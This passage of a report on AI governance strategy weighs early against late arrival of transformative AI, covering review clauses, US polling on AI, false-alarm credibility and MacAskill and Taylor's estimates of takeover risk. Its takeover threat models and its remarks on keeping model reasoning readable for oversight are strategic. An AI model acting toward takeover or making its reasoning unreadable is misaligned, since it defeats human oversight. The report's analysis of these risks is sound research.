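Review clauses require someone to reconsider a law but leave it in force in the meantime. They are less of a burden, taking mainly officials' time, and a good law doesn't lapse because a legislature was busy. But a review doesn't have to change anything. The EU threshold shows that a regulator can have the power to correct a number and still leave it alone. A law could instead raise or lower the number by formula each year unless the regulator objected. The number would then change even if the regulator did nothing, but a bad formula would make it worse unless someone intervened.

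If-then commitments specify precautions that a developer must take if its models reach a certain level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. They suit an uncertain timeline because the expensive precautions begin only when a model reaches that level, whether in 2028 or 2048. In the meantime, developers have to pay for regular testing, and somebody has to keep the tests up to date. The commitments fail if the tests don't detect a dangerous ability, or if nobody in 2026 thought to name the ability that matters in 2048. A company may also abandon a commitment when keeping it becomes expensive, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Putting a commitment into law would make it harder to abandon, but also harder to correct if the test proved to be bad.

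The legislature can instead set a general aim and let an agency or standards body write the technical details. The details can then change without a new statute, but writing them takes years and scarce expertise. Late standards and slow appointments of national authorities helped force the EU to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations*. Experts can also make mistakes that nobody else can challenge. Genus and Stirling cite Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. The people who know most about advanced AI mostly work for the companies that the standards would bind, so a standards body needs independent experts and enough money to keep them.

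The safest early measures mainly collect information or train officials. The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office open investigations, demand information and carry out inspections, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). If the office investigates the wrong model, it wastes some time and burdens a company somewhat, but it doesn't commit Europe to a mistaken view of AI for twenty years. What it learns can also improve later rules, for example by helping regulators choose a better threshold. This partly answers Croy, because regulators who watch a technology closely can make the modest forecasts needed to choose a correctable rule.

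Reporting requirements still depend on definitions. One might cover only leaks of personal information, for example. Companies can also give false figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the training computation that developers report. Information also does no good if nobody acts on it. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI while governments spend the 2030s collecting reports, governments will understand the technology much better by the end, but it will be very hard to change.

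## Public attitudes, and the cost of warnings that seem not to come true

Voters will influence whether governments correct their AI rules in the 2030s, and some governance work tries to change what voters think. If transformative AI is decades away, this work helps only if the changed attitudes last or lead to something else that lasts. It can also backfire if people later decide that the warnings were wrong.

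### What Americans think of AI

Since 2021, pollsters have asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The results below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Under-30s more concerned |
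|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% |

Nearly all of the overall increase came between December 2022 and August 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then the figure has changed by no more than two points, and the 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of 1.8 points, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The 2021 question was worded differently, but the jump is just as large when measured from 2022. Only adults under 30 have become much more worried since 2023.

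Advocates published two well-known open letters in the spring of 2023, one calling for a pause in training the largest models and the other warning of extinction. The letters may have contributed to the jump, but their effect can't be separated from ChatGPT's. The latest survey ended before the public learned of the summer's breaches by AI agents.

Polls from October 2026 also found pessimism about AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll found that 57% think AI is bad for society (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In that poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Yet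 half said AI was good for them personally.

Concern about jobs has grown most clearly. In June 2026, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024. Workers are less worried about their own jobs, but *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (dpa-AFX) reports a Gallup poll in which 27% feared that technology would soon make their jobs obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier and 13% in 2017.

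Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries surveyed than in the United States. American figures are therefore a poor guide to how much support AI rules would have elsewhere.

### How much it matters at elections

A voter can worry about AI and still choose a candidate for other reasons. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That put AI eleventh of sixteen issues, far behind the economy at 84%.

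AI ranks even lower when people have to name an issue themselves. In September 2026, only 1% of Americans named the advancement of computers or technology as the country's most important problem, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. Some people who worry about AI may have answered "unemployment" instead, but that was also at 1%. Respondents could give more than one answer, so technology didn't have to be their main concern to be counted.

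Exit polls in November seem to conflict with this, since more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote. But voters could name several major factors, and when they had to pick one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). This ranking is probably the better guide to what politicians will do when AI rules conflict with something else voters want.

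Local opposition to data centres has had more effect. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports that voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a construction ban in Ohio. In the article's own August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry.

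People who want safeguards for transformative AI should therefore be careful about counting these voters as allies. A company could satisfy many of them by supplying its own power and using less water, without making its models any safer. The measures could still last, though, and a ban on construction might delay transformative AI slightly if developers couldn't build elsewhere.

### Will today's attitudes last?

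Persuasion often wears off quickly. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), Alan Gerber and colleagues randomly varied when and how heavily a candidate for governor of Texas advertised in different parts of the state. The ads strongly affected voters' preferences, but the effect faded within weeks.

Longer conversations can do better. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested ten-minute doorstep conversations in which canvassers asked voters to think about a time when others had judged them for being different. Prejudice against transgender people fell, and the effect lasted at least three months, though that is a very small part of the wait until 2050.

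Suppose a campaign raises support for AI safety rules by 5 percentage points, and the effect halves every three months. After two years, only 0.02 points remain. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, a campaign in 2027 would have no direct effect on public opinion by then. To keep the 5 points, an organisation would have to win back half of them every three months. An early campaign would be justified only if it led voters or politicians to act while the effect lasted, for example by passing a law.

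Opinion about a technology can also change direction over decades, so public support or opposition built up through years of advocacy may not last. In Gallup's polls, support for nuclear power fell from 62% of Americans in 2010 to 44% in 2016, then recovered to 61% in 2025. California, however, kept its 1976 law barring new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a permanent way to dispose of their waste.

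Opposition to genetically modified food has been more stable in Europe. After campaigns by environmental groups in the late 1990s, supermarkets removed many products, and the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2010 about two-thirds of Europeans still told the EU's Eurobarometer survey that they were worried about such food. One possible reason is that few of them ever knowingly ate it, so they had little experience that could change their minds. People use AI every day, however, so they will keep revising their opinions of it.

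The best reason to expect today's attitudes toward AI to persist somewhat is that young people's attitudes have changed. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin found in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989) that political attitudes change most easily in early adulthood and become more stable afterwards. A 25-year-old who distrusts AI in 2026 will be 49 in 2050. But that general distrust may be a poor predictor of which rules the same person will support for a very different technology.

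### Downs's cycle

Public attention usually fades faster than opinion. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how attention fades in what he called the issue-attention cycle. At first only specialists worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Many become discouraged, bored or unwilling to think about it, and their attention moves to another problem, though the first may be no smaller than before.

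Terrorism is a clear example of the decline. A month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans named it as their top concern. By August 2026 fewer than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026). But the Department of Homeland Security, which Congress created in 2002, still exists. Downs had expected that agencies and programmes set up while the public is paying attention would usually outlast that attention and continue to have some effect.

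His own subject, the environment, has followed a similar path. Only 1% of Americans named it as the most important problem in Gallup's September poll, yet the Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, still operates. For anyone preparing for transformative AI to arrive late, public concern is therefore useful mostly because it gives governments a few years in which they can pass laws and set up institutions. The laws can then last because few people try to reopen the subject, as in the study of close referendums.

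Public attention to AI might not complete the cycle. Downs thought the cycle applied to problems that don't affect most people directly, and he expected attention to the environment to decline slowly because pollution was visible and people could blame a few rich companies. AI's harms could also be visible, and people could again blame a few rich companies. If AI puts many people out of work in the 2030s, the public won't need advocates to remind it of the problem. But if adoption is slow and unemployment stays low, interest could fade long before transformative AI arrives.

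### Parties and organised groups

Organisations can keep working on an issue when most people have stopped thinking about it. A group with members, staff and a budget can follow a bill through a committee in a year when no newspaper mentions AI, and can respond quickly when an incident revives public interest. It can do this without keeping 5% of the population persuaded. Someone with $1 million a year may therefore gain more lasting influence by building such a group than by advertising, though some groups close or change their aims.

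Political parties last longer than most advocacy groups, and American parties are only now taking positions on AI. From 2021 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be concerned about it, but by June 2025 the two were about even, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In an October 2026 ABC poll, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said AI was bad for society. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how large the shift was, but Democrats now seem more worried than Republicans. Among people planning to vote for Democrats, 54% called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34% of those planning to vote Republican.

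The public doesn't yet clearly favour either party on AI policy. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in July which party people agreed with on the issue, 51% said neither. The midterms may change that. In the August survey reported in the Talking Points Memo article, people who opposed data centres were more likely to intend to vote for Democrats, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics. The article argues that this gives Democrats a reason to put AI regulation on their agenda in the new Congress. The survey can't show that data centres changed anyone's vote, but a party may still act on the belief that they did.

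A party's position on AI would probably last much longer than a campaign's effect on individual voters, but it could also make AI law less secure. On climate, 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters now call the issue very important. If AI divided the parties like this, each new government might try to repeal the other side's rules. Federal programmes are already more likely to be cut or altered when control of Congress changes. An advocate who expects transformative AI in 2028 might accept help from whichever party is willing, but if it arrives in 2050, it matters more that both parties could accept the rules.

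### When the named year passes

Warnings about AI increasingly come with dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. *AI 2027* has a year in its title, but its authors meant it to illustrate how an early arrival might unfold, and their lead author's own median forecast was already later than 2027 when they were writing it.

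Ord warns in his Forethought essay that a huge number of people heard of the scenario without hearing this qualification. Many news outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction. He expects some people to dismiss its authors, and the wider community around them, if 2027 passes without incident. He says forecasters may intend a year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. If transformative AI takes until 2035, he says, people who work on catastrophic risks may have lost much of their influence by then because their ideas seem discredited.

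The danger has grown since he wrote, because the same group of forecasters now does expect AI that can replace human researchers to arrive during 2027. Even if they are right, the public may not notice. A company could automate most of its research while unemployment stays low and daily life looks much the same, and a newspaper reader could reasonably conclude that the warning was false.

A warning can also seem false because people acted on it. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might have misread the new year's date. Very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated. If a testing law prevents an AI disaster, its supporters will likewise struggle to prove that they were right.

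The public may also blame people who never made the prediction. It has little reason to distinguish a company executive who promised superintelligence by 2027 from a researcher who wanted an incident-reporting law, and politicians who oppose regulation would benefit from treating the two as the same. President Trump has already called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH.

### Do false alarms destroy trust?

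Research on natural disasters has produced mixed results. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American areas with different records of false alarms. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12–29%. This is consistent with people having stopped heeding warnings, although Simmons and Sutter measured casualties, not what people thought of the warnings.

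Other studies find much less harm. In 1996 hurricanes Bertha and Fran threatened South Carolina within two months of each other, but both came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, in *Crying Wolf* (1998), found that these false alarms had little influence on whether residents would leave their homes the next time. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, where most tornado warnings are false alarms. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates did not correlate with their county's actual record. People who don't keep track of false alarms are unlikely to trust warnings less because of them.

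Climate change is a closer comparison, since the predictions cover decades and the subject is political. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck, in *Apocalypse Now?* (2021), collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since 1970 and found that 48 were already past their dates. They worry that such failures undermine trust. But two-thirds of Democratic voters still call environmental policy very important, so the failed predictions evidently didn't end concern. The failures may have made it easier for opponents to ignore the better forecasts, but nobody has measured this effect well.

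This is only modestly reassuring about AI. Weather services are public agencies that most people have reason to trust, and people who ignore a hurricane warning soon find out whether they were right. Hurricanes also arrive often enough to remind people why warnings exist. Advocates of AI rules, by contrast, face well-funded opponents, and nobody has yet seen transformative AI. Their most important audience may be a few hundred legislators and officials, who are more likely than the general public to remember who warned them of what. A minister who used political capital on a threat that didn't appear may be reluctant to do so again.

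### How advocates can protect their credibility

Advocates can state a range of dates with probabilities, as Ord recommends. Some experimental evidence supports this. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with computer advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing made them follow it more often and decide better. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, and less than vague verbal statements of uncertainty did.

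The probabilities have to reach the audience, however. *AI 2027* came with long discussions of uncertainty, but journalists still reported the year. An organisation that wants people to remember "perhaps a one in four chance by 2030, and quite possibly not before 2050" should keep single years out of its titles and press releases, though it may get less attention.

Advocates can avoid arguing about when transformative AI will arrive by resting their case on visible harms. For example, supporters of a law that makes companies report breaches can point to breaches that have already happened. The public also worries more about hacking and jobs than about extinction. Advocates don't seem to have to choose between present harms and extinction, though. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk did not make participants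 less concerned about present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

But this approach supports only some measures. A hacked statistics portal cannot justify preparations for a loss of control over superhuman systems. Predictions of job losses can also fail. dpa-AFX reports that workers' fears have so far exceeded actual displacement, with unemployment steady at 4.1%. If most Americans expect fewer jobs and employment stays high until 2040, warnings about jobs could lose credibility in the same way as warnings about superintelligence.

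Some advocates argue that if transformative AI might come in three years, having governments ready in time is worth a later loss of credibility. Whether they are right depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose there is a 25% chance that it arrives within four years, and that a loud warning naming a year makes governments 10 percentage points more likely to be ready if it does. The expected gain is 2.5 points. If it arrives later, lost credibility makes governments 3 points less likely to be ready, an expected loss of 2.25 points, so the warning's net benefit is only 0.25 points. A warning that gives a range might add only 8 points in the early case but subtract only 1 point in the late case. Its net benefit would be 1.25 points, five times as much.

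The insurance argument is therefore a much better reason to warn people that transformative AI could arrive early than to name a year. The experiments on uncertainty also support this, so the best supported of these approaches is to give a range of dates and to argue for measures against visible harms mainly by citing those harms.

How long the damage lasts also matters. If the loss of credibility halves every five years, a loss of 3 points in 2030 shrinks to about 1.5 by 2035 and to less than 0.2 by 2050. By then the people who wrote the warnings may have retired, and most voters will have forgotten the warnings. A failed prediction for 2027 would therefore do the most harm if transformative AI arrived in the early or middle 2030s. If it arrived in 2050, the greater harm would be indirect, because a legislature that stopped listening in 2028 might not have set up institutions that could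 have lasted until then.

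## Whether effort counts for more if transformative AI comes early or late

Someone can believe that transformative AI is probably decades away and still choose work that helps only if it arrives soon. Suppose she gives early arrival a 10% chance but expects a year of her work to do nine times as much good if AI arrives early as if it arrives late. The two cases then contribute equally to the expected value of that year, since 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. If she thinks the multiple is higher than nine, she should prepare mainly for early arrival, even though she considers it unlikely. People with the same timelines can therefore choose different projects because they disagree about how much more good their work would do if AI came early.

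### Why early arrival might deserve extra weight

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post on a blog of the funder Coefficient Giving, considers when people will make the most important decisions about AI, since some will come before transformative AI arrives and others after. It starts from a rough guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how much importance falls in each period. It then multiplies the earliest period's share by three and the latest's by a third, which raises the earliest period's weight relative to the latest ninefold, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

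| Period of the decisions | Share of importance | Multiplier | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Decisions after 2036 go from the largest share to the smallest. The author bases the multipliers on two of Greenblatt's arguments, that early problems are more neglected, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, and that they are easier to target. People preparing for 2028 know which companies are likely to build the most powerful systems, roughly how they will do it, and who will be president of the United States. They can also use their current contacts, many of whom will have retired by 2046.

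These arguments make a multiplier above one plausible, but they don't show that it should be three. The author took the figures from a 2024 staff survey that asked a somewhat different question, and warns that they may be totally wrong. With milder multipliers of 1.5 and 2/3, the four shares would be about 24%, 27%, 21% and 28%, and the latest period would again have the largest share.

The choice of multiplier can also reverse a career decision. In the post's example, a student can start a policy job now or spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that makes her 40% more effective afterwards, until the benefit ends in 2036. Going by importance alone, the degree scores 63 points and the job 60. With the multipliers of three and a third, the degree scores 63 and the job 90. But if the benefit continued after 2036 and the milder multipliers were right, the degree would score higher again, by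 about 100 to 94.

Oscar Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that most of the danger may come from early arrival. Suppose there is a 30% chance of early arrival, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and a 70% chance of later arrival, with a 3% risk. About three quarters of the total risk then comes from the early case. However, Delaney also argues that if catastrophe is nearly certain after an early arrival, a little more work will hardly change the outcome, and it may do more good in a later case where success is still in doubt.

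He also thinks it is easier to switch from preparing for early arrival to preparing for late arrival than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. This is a good reason for a researcher to start with urgent questions, but a weaker reason for a movement to postpone recruitment, since it cannot make up twenty years of missed growth at the end.

Delaney thinks the arguments for focusing on early arrival are slightly stronger overall, and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile of one's timeline. On rough figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the 30th percentile for AGI falls in the mid-2040s, which makes the advice less urgent than it sounds. For the AI Futures Project's forecasters, that percentile would fall within the next year or so.

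### Advice from 2022

A forum post written shortly after ChatGPT's release in 2022 gave different advice on AI governance depending on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. For AGI before 2030, its author recommended working inside the existing AI companies and persuading their staff to take security seriously. The author also advised recruiters to look for senior researchers and highly motivated young people who could contribute within a few years, and funders to accept more risk, for example by backing a necessary organisation with good founders instead of waiting two years for ideal ones. For later AGI, the author favoured general recruitment, work with national governments and a community of AI safety researchers in China.

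The post attached a percentage to each recommendation, such as 90% for general recruitment after 2030 and 65% for work with governments. These confused several readers. Each percentage was the author's confidence that a strategy was more promising on one side of 2030 than on the other. It did not measure how much more promising the strategy was or how likely it was to work.

Other readers challenged the advice itself. One pointed out that moving the median of a broad distribution by two years changes the probability of arrival before any given date by only a few percentage points, which is a poor reason to overhaul a strategy. Another thought companies would adopt costly safeguards only when a powerful state required it, not because activists asked. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause supports this objection.

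The post gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030, where "strong" meant something like forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models during training. One critic compared AI with cyber weapons. In the late 1990s, people expected the private sector to lead in cyber weapons, but states went on to direct the largest attacks, even though private firms did much of the development. The forecast about policy could still prove right, since Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law and a government can be deeply involved in a technology without making it safer.

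Some of the advice is already out of date. The author recommended, with only 60% confidence, not publicising the risks of AGI before 2030, in case governments that knew little about it joined the race. Governments now know a good deal about it. The author also named OpenAI and DeepMind as the companies most likely to build an early AGI and did not mention Anthropic. These changes took four years, which supports the argument that people can target their work better if AGI arrives early. It also suggests that advice for 2046 should depend as little as possible on which companies are building AI today.

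### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that neglect and danger are only part of the comparison. They distinguish two ways to affect the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI systems take over from humanity. The other is to make the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. In simplified form,

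takeover impact = reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without takeover

trajectory impact = increase in that value × chance of avoiding takeover

The simplified formulas measure value on a scale from 0, for a future after a takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. Suppose a future without takeover is worth 0.27. A safety rule that reduces the chance of takeover by one percentage point then has an impact of 0.01 × 0.27, or 0.0027. If the chance of avoiding takeover is 80%, a safeguard against coups that raises the value of a future without takeover from 0.27 to 0.28 has an impact of 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. Many governance measures would both reduce the chance of takeover and improve the future if takeover is avoided, which the formulas leave out.

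Preventing an AI takeover is worth less if society is likely to waste the future anyway. Someone comparing early and late arrival of transformative AI therefore has to estimate, for each case, how much she could reduce the risk of takeover and how well the rest of the transition would go.

### Three scenarios

MacAskill and Taylor compare scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. This is a narrower milestone than transformative AI, though they expect it to lead there. Their last date is close to the earliest arrival date that this report counts as a long timeline.

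In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies automates AI research, and progress then accelerates quickly, mostly through better software. Governments have barely adopted AI and have no binding international agreements on it. People working on safety have plenty of money, partly from shares in AI companies, but too little time to spend it well.

By 2035, the United States will probably still lead in AI, but another company or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies, and China has a substantial chance of being ahead. AI investment may have slumped by then. Governments and firms will have had about ten years to get used to systems at least as good as today's.

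In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are equally likely to lead. AI has long been part of ordinary economic life, and the acceleration is probably slower. One reason is that researchers will probably automate software improvements before chip design and production, which take longer to produce results. Another is that if each improvement is difficult and expensive, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. Institutions would have more warning, and could hire large numbers of human-level AI workers to help them respond.

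### The estimates

Each author estimated the value of the future without takeover at each date by multiplying four probabilities. They assume that nearly all the value comes from getting close to the best achievable future, and that any of four failures would probably prevent this. "Extreme concentration" means fewer than twenty people control almost all the world's resources. People have "good-enough values" if honest reflection would eventually lead them to the right ones. The last row of probabilities covers both failures in that reflection, such as fixing one's values too early, and failures to strike bargains between groups with different values.

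| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
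| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's values are much lower than Taylor's, mainly because he thinks few people have good-enough values. But the choice between dates depends only on the ratios. Work on takeover has the same impact in 2027 and 2035 when

reduction in 2027 × 0.21 = reduction in 2035 × 0.27

Work in the 2027 scenario therefore has to reduce the risk of takeover by 1.29 times as many percentage points (0.27/0.21) as work in the 2035 scenario to be as valuable. On MacAskill's figures, the ratio is 1.54 (0.068/0.044). Neither ratio accounts for how likely each scenario is.

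The same method gives ratios of 1.93 and 1.58 between 2045 and 2035, so work on preventing a takeover in 2045 would have to reduce the risk by 58–93% more than work for 2035 to be equally valuable. Taylor's probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which lowers her ratio to about 1.75. Preventing a takeover in 2045 is then worth somewhat more than half as much as preventing one in 2035. On MacAskill's figures, it is worth nearly as much as preventing one in 2027.

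### What this means for different resources

MacAskill and Taylor favour the early scenario for people who can already do direct work on takeover. They find it plausible that experienced researchers and policy-makers could reduce the risk by enough to exceed the ratios of 1.29 and 1.54, because few other people could help in time.

They favour arrival dates around 2035 for funders. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two, since new organisations must hire and train staff. With more time, the money can grow and there are more projects to spend it on. The effective altruism movement, which provides much of the field's support, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. Part of this gain would disappear if governments had taken over the best projects by then.

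They tentatively think that work on the quality of the future counts for more if transformative AI comes in 2045 than in 2027. They expect takeover to be less likely after a longer wait, so improvements to the future are more likely to matter. They are unsure which date would let people improve the future more. Researchers would understand the problem better by 2045, because serious public analysis of AI-enabled coups began only in the last few years. But the people now trying to improve the future have friends and former colleagues in the leading companies, and they would have much less influence if a government project or a Chinese one were leading by then.

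This last conclusion depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% for early arrival and 90% for late arrival, late work would have an advantage by a factor of 1.29. Anyone who expected to lose more than about 22% of her ability to improve the future would then do better to prepare for early arrival. Losing access to the leading companies could easily reduce that ability by that much.

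### How much depends on China and concentrated power

Forethought published the estimates as a rough research note, and both authors express serious doubts about them. Taylor calls several of her numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure about the last row of probabilities. They had expected the future to go best if transformative AI arrived later, and changed their minds partly because they came to think China was more likely to lead if it took a long time to arrive. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first.

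MacAskill's estimate of the chance that China wins the race rises from 5% in 2027 to 50% in 2045. In their note, MacAskill and Taylor argue that China may learn to make advanced chips and may be able to build factories faster, which would matter more if later progress depended on chip production. These reasons seem too general to support such a large change, and one reader objected that the note hardly explains why the United States should lose its lead.

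Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive lead, one that no other country can challenge, at 10%, 30% and 50% in the three scenarios. If China does gain one, she puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50%. For the United States, she estimates the chance of a decisive lead at 85%, 55% and 35%, and the risk of a coup after one at 22%, 10% and 7%. If a Chinese lead carried only the American level of risk, her three values would be about 0.22, 0.31 and 0.20. The 2035 scenario would still be the best, and the break-even ratio between 2027 and 2035 would rise from 1.29 to 1.44.

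The 2045 value stays low in this test because Taylor's last two probabilities are also lower for that date. She thinks a Chinese lead would make an open society less likely, and she worries that ideologies created with AI will distort people's values over a long wait. Her low estimate for late arrival depends heavily on these two fears. If both probabilities stayed at their 2035 levels, the 2045 value would rise to 0.32, slightly above the 2035 value. MacAskill notes that the first problem may reduce the second, since a state that controls information might be better at protecting people from such ideologies.

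The early scenario's disadvantage depends less on China. MacAskill and Taylor attribute it mainly to a greater risk of extreme power concentration, and lowering Taylor's estimate of the risk of an American coup in 2027 from 22% to 10% would reduce her break-even ratio to about 1.15. But in the table, the estimates for extreme concentration make 2035 only 5% better than 2027 for Taylor and 8% better for MacAskill, while those in the two rows on values and reflection together make it 25% and 47% better. Those two rows partly reflect milder concentration of power, such as among a hundred people, but they are also the hardest to estimate. The ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 are best treated as a warning that an early success might be worth less than it seems.

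### A different world at arrival

MacAskill and Taylor's scenarios divide the future into a few broad possibilities, while in his Forethought essay Ord stresses how much else could change. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, he expects much the same politicians, companies and technology as today. By 2035, a financial crash may have wiped out the leading AI companies, or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan may have cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Unemployment could be above 10%, and voters might support restrictions on AI that no politician would propose now. He points out that the past nine years included a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine. If transformative AI arrives in 2046, there will have been five more American presidential elections by then.

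This affects which projects are worth starting. Ord suggests being more open to ideas that would fail in today's politics, less willing to compromise one's values to please the people who now run governments and companies, and spending less time on daily news about which company is ahead. In his interview with Wiblin, he says that national or international projects become more likely to replace companies at the frontier the longer transformative AI takes to arrive, and that mass unemployment could make slowing AI down a popular policy.

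Work inside a particular company probably carries over least, since other companies may be leading by 2046. Delaney thinks American government policy matters on almost every timeline, while policy in China and in middle-sized powers matters more on longer ones. The American government will still exist in 2046, though a particular rule may no longer be in force. MacAskill and Taylor likewise see more value in supporting AI safety research in China if transformative AI arrives late, because a research community takes years to build and Chinese attitudes are more likely to matter by then. The 2022 post warned against presenting this work as a contest with the United States, since Chinese developers might come to see safety as something Americans were trying to impose on them.

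Methods of checking compliance with an arms-control agreement could also remain useful. Ord mentions physical inspections, matched reductions in computing power, and chips that report their location. Location reporting would need new designs for each generation of chips, and the old chips would take years to go out of use. Experience negotiating inspections and matched reductions depends less on the hardware, so it is a better use of effort for someone who expects a long wait.

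Ord also thinks people underrate moral norms. Most scientists don't want to clone humans, so nobody has to inspect every laboratory to stop them. Many current AI models reason in ordinary language, which lets developers check what the models are doing. Ord would like AI researchers to feel about making that reasoning unreadable much as scientists feel about human cloning. He thinks such a norm becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. But AI in 2046 may not reason in words, so a broader norm against building systems that nobody can inspect would be more likely to still apply.

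People disagree about how much of today's work will still be useful if transformative AI comes late. Replying to Ord, one critic argued that work aimed at early arrival transfers well to late arrival, and that work aimed at late arrival transfers less well to early arrival. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, since urgent projects train researchers who can later move to other problems, but they add that putting off all the work for late arrival would have drawbacks. The critic is probably right about skills and knowledge, but the claim is less convincing for contacts and for plans that assume today's companies and techniques.

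### One person and a whole field

The 2022 post accepts that a funder should consider the full range of arrival dates. But it argues that this is too demanding for most individuals and organisations, who should instead choose a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem. This is sensible if different people choose different years, but if everyone chooses 2028, the field has no plan for transformative AI arriving in 2046.

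Even when most people in a field should prepare for early arrival, it can be better for a few to prepare for late arrival. Suppose, as an invented example, that a field has 100 people and each can do 3 units of good by preparing for early arrival. Ten people could instead do 5 units each by preparing for late arrival, because a few slow projects have to start now, but anyone else who did so would do only 1 unit. The field does 300 units of good if everyone prepares for early arrival, 320 if ten people start the slow projects and the rest prepare for early arrival, and 140 if everyone prepares for late arrival.

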